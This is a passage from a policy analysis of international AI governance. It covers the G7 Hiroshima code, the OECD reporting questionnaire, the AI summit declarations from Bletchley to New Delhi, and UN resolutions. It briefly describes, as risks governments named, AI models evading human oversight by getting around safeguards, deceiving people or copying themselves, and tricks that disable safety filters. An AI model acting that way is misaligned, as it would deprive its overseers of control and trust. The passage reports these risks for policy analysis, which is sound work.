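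Developers should document their tests and keep the technical documentation up to date. They should also try to make their datasets and design decisions traceable, so that someone investigating a fault can find its source.

When a test finds a problem, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation". The code has no specific rule for a problem that nobody can fix. A developer in that position could look to the preamble's general ban on substantial risks, but would have to decide for itself whether the ban applied.

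Under the second action, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and respond to what they find. The advice on outside help is much weaker. Developers "are encouraged to consider" making it easier for users and third parties to report flaws, for example by offering bounties, so a company that considered a bounty programme and rejected it would still have followed the advice.

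The fifth action is firmer. Organisations "are expected to establish and disclose" their policies on AI governance and risk management, update them regularly and train staff in them. Outsiders can check a company's website to see whether it has published such a policy. However, the code does not specify which risks the policy must rule out, so a vague policy would satisfy the code just as a strict one would.

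#### Reporting to the public and sharing information

Under the third action, developers should publish a transparency report with "meaningful information" for every significant new release. The suggested contents are much the same as those in the White House commitments. The report should be clear enough for customers to understand what the model's output means and which uses are appropriate.

The request for a public report is one of the more useful parts of the code, because a missing report is easy to notice. It would be more useful with a deadline. The code sets no date for the report, so a developer could publish it months after releasing the model, when customers have already built products on it.

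The fourth action is to share safety information with other developers, governments, academics and civil society, on much the same subjects as in the White House commitments. If a developer discovered a trick that disabled the safety filters on its own model and probably on its competitors', the G7 would want it to share that. But developers are to share "as appropriate" and in a way that protects intellectual property, and the text sets no deadline. A company that preferred to keep quiet could cite this wording in its defense.

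#### Security and the marking of AI content

The sixth action calls for "robust security controls" covering buildings, computer systems and theft by employees. It also asks developers to have a process for managing vulnerabilities and to review their security regularly. Its provisions on model weights and insider threats closely follow the White House commitments. They aim to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release" of model weights, so a developer can still decide to publish them.

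The seventh action follows most of the White House commitment on marking AI-generated content, but the code does not limit it to sound and images. The difference may be small in practice, because the action applies only "where technically feasible", and a developer that considers text watermarks too unreliable can cite that condition as a reason not to mark text.

#### Research, standards and data

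The eighth action is strongly worded but requires oddly little. Organisations "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety, security and trustworthiness, and to investing in tools that reduce risk. The code sets no amount, so a laboratory would comply whether it had one safety researcher or three hundred. The ninth action asks developers to prioritise systems that address problems in areas such as climate change, health and education, and to support digital literacy.

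The last two actions encourage developers to help write international technical standards and to use them where appropriate. They also encourage developers to reduce bias by managing the quality of their training data, to stop models from revealing confidential data, and to respect privacy and copyright. The only statement firmer than encouragement is that developers should comply with the law, which they are already required to do.

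#### Is so much discretion justified?

There are decent reasons for the loose wording. The code is open to universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies, and a testing schedule that suits Google could be impractical for a university. G7 members also have different legal systems, and the text lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. The G7 offered the code as guidance "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

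These reasons explain the code's lack of budgets and test scores better than they explain its other gaps. The code could have asked every developer to publish its transparency report by the day of release, and to explain publicly why it considered an action inappropriate, without favouring one legal system over another. Public explanations would have preserved developers' discretion while letting outsiders see how they used it. The questionnaire partly serves this purpose.

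### How the Reporting Framework works

In the code, the G7 promised to work with the OECD and others on "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. Italy took up this work during its 2024 G7 presidency. In their Trento declaration of 15 March, ministers asked the OECD to help, and it drafted a questionnaire with businesses, academics and civil society.

The OECD tested the draft between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms. The OECD then set out to shorten the text, remove overlaps with other reporting schemes and build an online form. It also planned a brand for participants to use. The finished Reporting Framework opened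 on 7 February 2025.

The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* set out the procedure:

1. An organisation in an eligible jurisdiction fills in the questionnaire. It has to answer every question.
2. It attests that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time.
3. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They may ask for extra information, which stays private.
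4. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website. If the organisation has also committed to the code, the OECD displays its name and logo there.
5. The organisation completes the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. The OECD may ask for additional submissions in between.

The questions follow the code's eleven actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, they include how an organisation assesses and manages risk, reports incidents and shares information.

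Under the pilot rules, the OECD's staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and being on the list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

A company might hire outside experts to red-team its new model, then describe the arrangement in its answers to the OECD and link to its testing policy. The OECD's staff confirm that there is an answer and that the link opens, but they do not contact the experts. Once the OECD has published the report, a hospital thinking of buying the model can compare the company's answer with a competitor's, and a journalist can track down the experts and ask what they found. If the experts had only two days with the model, the company might never mention it, because it has attested that its information is accurate, not that it includes everything readers would want to know.

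The OECD may remove an organisation from the list if it misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information, gives information that it does not itself believe to be accurate, or acts in a way that does not match its answers. The last ground is potentially the most important because it covers what companies do as well as what they write. But the OECD does not check the substance of the answers, so somebody else would normally have to discover the mismatch. The penalty is also small, since the organisation only loses a logo on a web page.

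The Trento declaration had called for ways of "monitoring the application of the Code". The Reporting Framework is a weak form of monitoring, closer to organised self-description. It still improves on the code alone, under which outsiders had to search for each company's policies and guess which actions they related to. When a company publishes a specific answer under its own name, critics can also more easily expose inconsistencies later. CAIDP called the first reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability", while urging the G7 to turn the code's principles into enforceable law.

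### Who has reported, and what the OECD learned

Published counts of the reports differ, partly because organisations kept submitting them. The figures below come from CAIDP, the *Reporting Framework* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Perset and Fialho Esposito's OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), and Japanese journalist 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026).

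| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 April 2025 | 17 | Organisations in the first group of published reports | CAIDP |
| April 2025 | 19 | First responses on the OECD website | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| 25 September 2025 | 20 | Submissions analysed in the OECD paper | Perset and Fialho Esposito |
| 4 May 2026 | 25 | Organisations that had published reports by then | CAIDP |
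| 2 October 2026 | 31 | Published answers to version 2.0 | 春夏冬 |

The OECD says on its website that the first round had 25 reports and that the 2025 paper analyses them, but the paper's abstract mentions 20. The other five probably arrived after the analysis.

CAIDP's list of the first group includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven Japanese companies (among them NEC and SoftBank), the Canadian telecoms company Telus, and a preparatory school. Meta, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI are not on it. Four of the leading developers had described their practices in a common format within three months of the launch, which is a respectable start. But the total also includes organisations that build nothing close to a frontier model, so it is a poor measure of how much of the industry's most dangerous work the framework covers.

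Perset and Fialho Esposito compare how the 20 organisations approached risk management, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and work in the wider public interest, and call their findings "preliminary insights". According to the Japanese ministry, participants said the exercise helped them build internal capacity and coordinate their work. This is plausible, because a company that has to answer questions on eleven subjects must get its security, legal and research staff to agree on what its practices are.

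The evidence is limited because the organisations volunteered and described their own practices. The sample probably leans towards those with practices worth reporting. The paper shows which practices companies are willing to claim in public, but it cannot establish how well they carry them out or whether any model is safer as a result.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD began piloting a revised questionnaire in March 2026 and launched it in May. Version 1 was mainly for organisations that develop advanced AI, while version 2.0 is also open to those that deploy it or provide it to others. The OECD also simplified the process with small and medium-sized firms in mind. IT-Online reported at the launch that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire.

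Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, counted 56 new members of the Hiroshima Process, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon. They cannot all be new, since Google and OpenAI had already published reports in April 2025. They had presumably agreed to answer the new version.

Organisations can submit answers at any time, and the OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis. According to 春夏冬, the answers of 31 organisations to version 2.0 became public on 2 October. The first group, in April 2025, had 19 organisations. Each group includes seven Japanese organisations, so the growth came from other countries.

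The 31 also fall well short of the 50 or more that had pledged to take part. Some of the rest may be late, as the OECD accepts reports all year. But many companies received public credit in May for pledging to report, and their answers were still not public in October. Opening the framework to deployers makes the totals harder to interpret as well, because a bank that uses a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model each count as one organisation.

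### What later G7 statements added

The G7 calls the code a "living document" that it will review and update. So far it has focused on the questionnaire, which in 2026 still followed the same eleven actions. In later statements, the G7 has mostly praised the process, found new uses for it or dealt with AI risks outside it.

#### Canada, 2025

Under Canada's presidency, the G7 shifted its emphasis to getting businesses to use AI. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* summarises its aims as economic growth, better public services and stronger global cooperation, while addressing social, environmental and ethical challenges. In an annex, the leaders planned to use the results of the Hiroshima Process "to foster trust", treating safety practices largely as a way to encourage adoption.

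In their Montréal declaration of 9 December, the G7 (2025) ministers also recognised the Reporting Framework's role in building users' trust and asked the OECD for guidance to help people understand the published reports. This request was sensible, since a report does little for accountability if customers cannot understand it. In a statement on AI in October 2025, summarised by HM Treasury (2025), the G7's group of financial cybersecurity experts encouraged governments to monitor developments and deal early with the cyber risks that AI may pose.

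#### Paris, 29 May 2026

The G7 (2026) ministerial declaration from Paris commends the revised Reporting Framework and calls it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to risk assessment and reporting closer together. It also welcomes the growth of the Friends Group, the states inside and outside the G7 that support the process.

The declaration's main addition was a plan for talks on making different risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. If one company rates its model a "medium" biological risk and another rates its own "level 3", a regulator currently has no simple way to tell which model is more dangerous. The talks were to include the OECD and an international network of government bodies that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The declaration sets neither a common scale nor a date for agreeing on one.

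The G7's wording also changed slightly, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in 2023 to "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" in the ministers' texts from Montréal and Paris. The loss of "safe" is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the Paris text still covers design flaws and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for developing chemical and biological capabilities. But the safety of frontier models was plainly not the main focus in Paris. The British government's account, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, led with children and small businesses.

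#### Evian, 17 June 2026

None of the nine statements G7 leaders adopted at Evian was about AI alone. The main passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for the financial sector and jobs. They also asked the cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". They placed no new expectations on developers and did not mention the Hiroshima code.

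On 12 June, before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* described the order as a demand to block foreign nationals. Either way, the other G7 members had just learned that Washington could cut off their access. At the summit, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore it, and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined them for a working lunch.

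The code was absent partly because it covers how developers should behave, whereas the urgent question at Evian was which countries could use the models at all. Macron went further than the written statement in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), saying the leaders had agreed to work on a platform through which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. Ministers were due to finalise the work in September. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to his counterparts that month about an organisation to tackle AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

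#### The chair's statement of 20 October 2026

The digital ministers next met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on frontier AI. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a discussion, so it commits the other members even less than a joint declaration would.

It was, however, the most direct of these G7 texts about the risks. 春夏冬, working from the Japanese ministry's provisional translation, reports that it covered cybersecurity problems, malicious use, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The code includes the narrower danger of models copying themselves, but neither the code nor the Paris declaration mentions loss of control by name.

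The ministers discussed what providers of frontier models could do at every stage of development, including before release. The code's first action covers the same subject, and the ministers' statement did not turn the options into new requirements. It went further on cooperation between governments, calling for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that the ministers also discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk.

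To do this, the G7 would draw on existing work, including the Reporting Framework, the evaluation network and the international standards bodies. As 春夏冬 points out, this suits Japan because it can contribute a process it already runs and avoid competing over who designs a new institution. The G7 would also be relying on a questionnaire whose answers nobody verifies.

The statement's only institutional idea was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models, including during serious, fast-moving developments. The ministers left this as an option and did not decide to create the group. Four G7 groups currently handle parts of the subject: one on digital policy, one on cybersecurity, one of financial cyber experts and one under the foreign ministries. If an AI system attacked banks in several countries, all four might have reason to act.

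## What did states agree at the AI summits?

At the AI summits, a much wider group of governments than the G7, sometimes including China, negotiated declarations about the risks of AI and what governments would do about them, whereas the G7's texts mostly concern how developers should behave. Four summits have been held so far, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. States were most specific about dangerous capabilities at Seoul. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

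### Bletchley, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI and then addresses two groups of risks. The first comes from systems already in use in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. Here the signatories recognise the need to address issues including human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and warn about deceptive content.

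The second group of risks comes from frontier AI. The declaration covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the time, and "specific narrow AI" whose capabilities could cause harm. A specialised model for designing proteins could therefore qualify. The signatories see risks in deliberate misuse and in "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means a model doing something its developers did not want. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

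The declaration's best-known sentence is "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Notably, 28 states accepted this wording, including the United States and China, though it is cautious. "Potential" implies no particular probability, and the states did not define "catastrophic" or mention human extinction. They also made only a modest commitment, affirming that it was especially urgent to deepen their understanding of these risks and how to address them. This was a defensible place to start in 2023, since they also acknowledged that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

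The main verb of commitment is "resolve", which appears four times. States resolve to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. They come closest to promising action with the phrase "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide when action is appropriate.

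The states also set a two-part agenda. Together they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would build policies based on those risks, including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. The policies may differ "based on national circumstances", so a government with a small research team and a strategy paper could say it was following the agenda.

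The states say developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. They encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. This encouragement is weaker than the White House commitments of that July, in which companies agreed to publish some of their results.

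The declaration sets no deadlines for this work, and its only follow-up is that the states "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

### Seoul, May 2024

At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten states and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent, on 21 May. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces all three texts.

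#### The leaders' two texts

The Seoul Declaration refers to a "broad range of risks" but names no particular danger. The leaders describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the organisers had dropped "Safety" from the summit's name, so the agenda had started to widen before the Paris summit. The leaders support efforts to create or expand safety institutes and "strive to promote cooperation" on safety research. They look forward to a third summit in France but set no deadline.

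The Statement of Intent is about the science of AI safety. The leaders "intend to coordinate our efforts" and share an "ambition" to develop an international network. This "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together.

Joint evaluations would make it easier to compare countries' results. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes use different tests to check whether the same model can help with cyberattacks, and only one institute finds the results alarming. It would be hard to tell whether the model behaved differently or one of the tests was harder.

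#### The ministers and severe risk

The Ministerial Statement contains the most precise description of danger in any of the summit declarations. The ministers recognise that two kinds of capability could pose severe risks:

- A model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could evade human oversight, by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission.

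For the second kind, the ministers wrote "capability or propensity". A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to, and a propensity is what it tends to do without such prompting. The difference matters for testing because an evaluator who asks a model to copy itself to another computer learns whether it can, but not whether it would try during ordinary work.

The ministers then planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit, which opened less than nine months later.

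A shared threshold would have filled a gap in the Seoul commitments, under which each company chose its own. One company might set its threshold at any useful help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, while another might set it only at the ability to guide the novice through the whole process. With a shared threshold, an official could have compared both companies' models against one standard.

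The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" means the threshold would depend on what a model can do before the company adds safeguards. This is sensible because filters sometimes fail, and someone who steals the model weights can often remove the filters.

The ministers did not say what a government would do about a model that crossed a threshold, and their wording was noncommittal. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks", but the ministers had written only that they "plan to collaborate", and they described the proposals as an "ambition". A government could take part in a few meetings, produce nothing and still have done what it planned. Even so, this was the easiest undertaking in the summit declarations to check, because it named a product and a target date.

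Elsewhere the ministers "recognize our role" in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries. They accept that this is their job but do not promise to do it. The sentence covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, so it would exclude a powerful model that a company used only internally. The ministers similarly recognise an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

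Most of the rest of the Seoul ministerial statement is about innovation and inclusivity, which each have their own section. The ministers want small firms and universities to have better access to AI resources, encourage developers to use less energy, and support retraining for workers. They also commit to promoting AI education and call for more cooperation with developing countries. States had raised some of these subjects at Bletchley, where they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but had not given them separate sections.

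### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. The title of its declaration, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects the change of emphasis. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), its five themes are public interest AI, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance.

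The signatories' priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, and making AI sustainable. The word "safe" still appears, but mainly in a list of adjectives with others such as "ethical" and "trustworthy".

The passage on safety is mostly about earlier summits. States credit the Bletchley and Seoul summits with advancing cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. They also commit to keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information, such as convincing fake news reports, and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention chemical or biological weapons, models that escape human control, or the thresholds that ministers had planned to discuss before this summit.

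France, India, Germany and others took a practical step in another field at the Paris summit by launching a platform for public interest AI. The summit statement refers to other events due later in 2025 for follow-up, including a summit in Kigali, but sets no deadline for governments to report.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first AI summit in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at about 600,000. The organisers built the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven pillars, which they called chakras. Ninety countries and two international organisations endorsed the final declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

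| Pillar | What states want | Initiative they mention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI for all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
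| Science | Better access to AI research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI that helps people get knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging lessons |
| Human capital | Training for workers and officials, and wider AI literacy | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Voluntary principles and an infrastructure playbook |

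States promise very little under any of these headings. Their usual verb is "take note", which appears six times and, in diplomatic drafting, means to acknowledge that something exists without necessarily approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, which is unusually often for a text that already has no legal force. The states "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity, and they look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but they set no date for doing so.

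#### What "secure and trusted AI" asks for

The pillar on secure and trusted AI has two short paragraphs. The first begins with the rationale that such AI is "foundational to building trust" and helps societies and economies gain as much as possible from the technology. Governments at New Delhi wanted security so that people would trust AI enough to use it, whereas at Bletchley they had wanted safety because models might cause catastrophic harm.

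The signatories say it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" more deeply. They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They do not specify what AI should be secure against. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) described the declaration as cautious about safety risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these risks.

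In the second paragraph, the states recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. This could be useful to a health ministry with no AI testers of its own, which might take a benchmark from the platform, translate it and test a diagnostic chatbot before buying it. But the states don't ask developers or governments to do anything in either paragraph. At Bletchley, they had at least assigned developers a strong responsibility for safety.

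Singh and colleagues report that the summit had a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an AI Safety Commons for testing and evaluation in the Global South. In the declaration that states later endorsed, "secure" replaced "safe" in the corresponding pillar, and the Commons was described as "trusted" instead of as a safety commons.

Negotiators settled the declaration's wording on secure and trusted AI before the summit, so what delegates said about safety there did not change what they endorsed. The passage in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is identical to the one in the final version. India released the declaration a day after its expected date to collect more signatures, Free Malaysia Today reported.

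### What companies promised at New Delhi

On 19 February the Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen participating companies, while The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven organisations: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India.

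Under the first commitment, the companies will publish statistical insights into how people use AI, drawn from anonymised and aggregated usage data, according to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026). The aim, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, is to give policymakers evidence about the effects on jobs, skills, productivity and the wider economy. A labour ministry could, for instance, see whether accountants mostly ask a chatbot to check their work or to do it for them. Governments can't easily get this information elsewhere, because only the companies have it.

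The second is to strengthen how companies test their models across languages and cultures, particularly those that developers have neglected. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome it as the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they concern safety. Multilingual testing can improve safety, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss it in a less common language. But the stated purpose is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets, which a company could pursue by testing how well its model answers farmers' questions in Marathi. TIME reported that the commitments did not overtly mention the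 earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on risk. Several of these companies had promised at Seoul to stop developing a model they could not make safe, and their New Delhi commitments neither repeat nor replace that promise.

### From safety to access and growth

Set side by side, the safety passages became shorter and less specific after Seoul.

| Summit | Dangers in the safety passages | Main undertaking | Key verb | Date set |
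| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Shared research and national policies based on risk | "resolve" | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Thresholds for severe risk, cooperation on safety science | "plan", "intend" | Threshold proposals before the French summit |
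| Paris, 2025 | Threats to the integrity of information | Continued work on those threats and on transparency | "will keep" | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None beyond recognising that security matters | "recognize" | None |

Singh and colleagues measured the change by counting references to "AI safety" in the declarations. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none at New Delhi. The first two figures look a little high, since "safety" appears 12 times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration and eight times in that of the Seoul Declaration. They may have included titles or annexes, but the trend is the same with either set of figures.

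The states' commitments changed along with their vocabulary. Word counts alone can't show this, because a government can use "safety" constantly and promise nothing. In the Ministerial Statement, states promised proposals on thresholds, which a researcher could have asked an official to produce in February 2025. The New Delhi text contains no commitment that could be followed up in a comparable way.

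### Dilution, or a wider set of priorities?

Several critics think governments abandoned the most important subject. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", Free Malaysia Today reported. She took its broad support as a bad sign. The United States had refused to endorse the Paris statement, and she thought its approval of this one showed that the agenda suited the AI industry. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome reflected none of this discussion.

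The opposing view is that most of the world always had different concerns. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, argues that global cooperation can legitimately be organised around spreading AI to the people who lack it, and that governments need not deal with safety first. She also worries that rules designed only around frontier developers could entrench the countries and companies that already dominate. Carnegie India has an interest in the summit, since it was a knowledge partner to one of the working groups and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons. The Indian government made a similar case. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the company commitments put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next.

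In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis criticises the declaration for lacking specific commitments on enforceable safety standards. He also finds it striking that states did not mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue, which was due to open in Geneva that July. But he points out that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, and he considers India's emphasis on health, farming and education a "useful corrective" to debates about existential risk and competition between companies.

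The case for wider priorities is strong. For a country where few people can use AI at all, the price of computing power is a more immediate problem than a model that copies itself, and its government is entitled to raise it. This explains why the declarations came to cover access and training, but not why they stopped covering severe risk. Developing countries could evidently support both in the same document, since ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had agreed at Seoul to a text that covered biological weapons and loss of human control as well as education and digital divides.

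India more likely left this out because it wanted a text that almost everyone could endorse, including a US administration hostile to international rules on AI. TIME quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the US endorsement that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which fits that position. India's motive remains a guess, because the draft of 10 February does not show which government asked for what. Russia, which was not on the Bletchley list, also endorsed the New Delhi text, and a larger group generally has less to agree on.

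### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) lists two priorities, which are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second priority puts safety back on the agenda, at least for the use of AI. The organisers have kept the framework open enough to respond to new developments and plan a series of consultations before the summit.

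The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti as the government's delegate. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. The council wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit, but it has not announced any plan to revive the work on thresholds.

In his essay on safety in the Carnegie India collection, Tejas Bharadwaj proposes that Switzerland, as host, lead talks on what "secure" and "trustworthy" should mean in practice and what norms should follow. He also suggests that it start discussions on an institution modelled on CERN that would audit AI models independently, since evaluations are expensive and mostly done by large companies and a few governments. He sees little interest among the leading AI powers in a global watchdog like the one for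 nuclear energy. An auditing body would be a smaller step, because it could publish its findings without having power over anyone. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Switzerland's, in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

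## What do the UN texts and the leaders' calls of 2026 add?

The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite, but all 193 UN members can take part in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI therefore have wider backing than any summit declaration, though they are no more binding. In 2024 and 2025 the Assembly used them to agree on general principles and create two bodies. In autumn 2026 two much smaller groups made more specific demands, the first in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the second in the Paris Call.

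### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. It covers only non-military AI.

Much of its practical advice resembles the commitments companies had made at the White House. States encourage testing for risks before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report flaws, and labels or watermarks that identify AI-generated content. They also address human rights and development, which the companies had barely touched. In the firmest passage, they call on governments and others to stop using AI systems that nobody could operate in line with international human rights law. Police use of face recognition to pick out members of an ethnic minority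 would be an obvious example.

The resolution has no separate expectations for frontier models. The dangers it lists include accidents, malicious use, discrimination and loss of privacy, but it sets no tests for developers to run or limits for them to respect.

China led the second resolution, *Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote and with American support. Capacity-building here means helping countries get the computers, data, training and expertise they need to use AI and to have a say in its rules. States also call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Beijing regards those controls as discriminatory, so the phrase can be read as a criticism of them. But it is general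 enough that the United States could accept it without changing its export rules.

The two governments supported each other's resolutions while competing hard over the technology. Their mutual support was encouraging as diplomacy but weak evidence that they agreed on safety, because neither resolution required either government to do anything it did not already want to.

### The Global Digital Compact and the two new bodies

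World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN agreement. Russia tried to amend the pact at the last minute, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7 to set the amendment aside. Most of the compact covers digital subjects other than AI, such as internet access, online safety and data. In its AI section, states committed to set up a scientific panel and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding of AI capacity-building.

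The Assembly took another eleven months to agree how the two bodies would work, adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for applications, with no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same institution, and the Assembly appointed them. The panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. For example, it can report that models have become better at hacking, but it is not supposed to recommend which models governments should ban.

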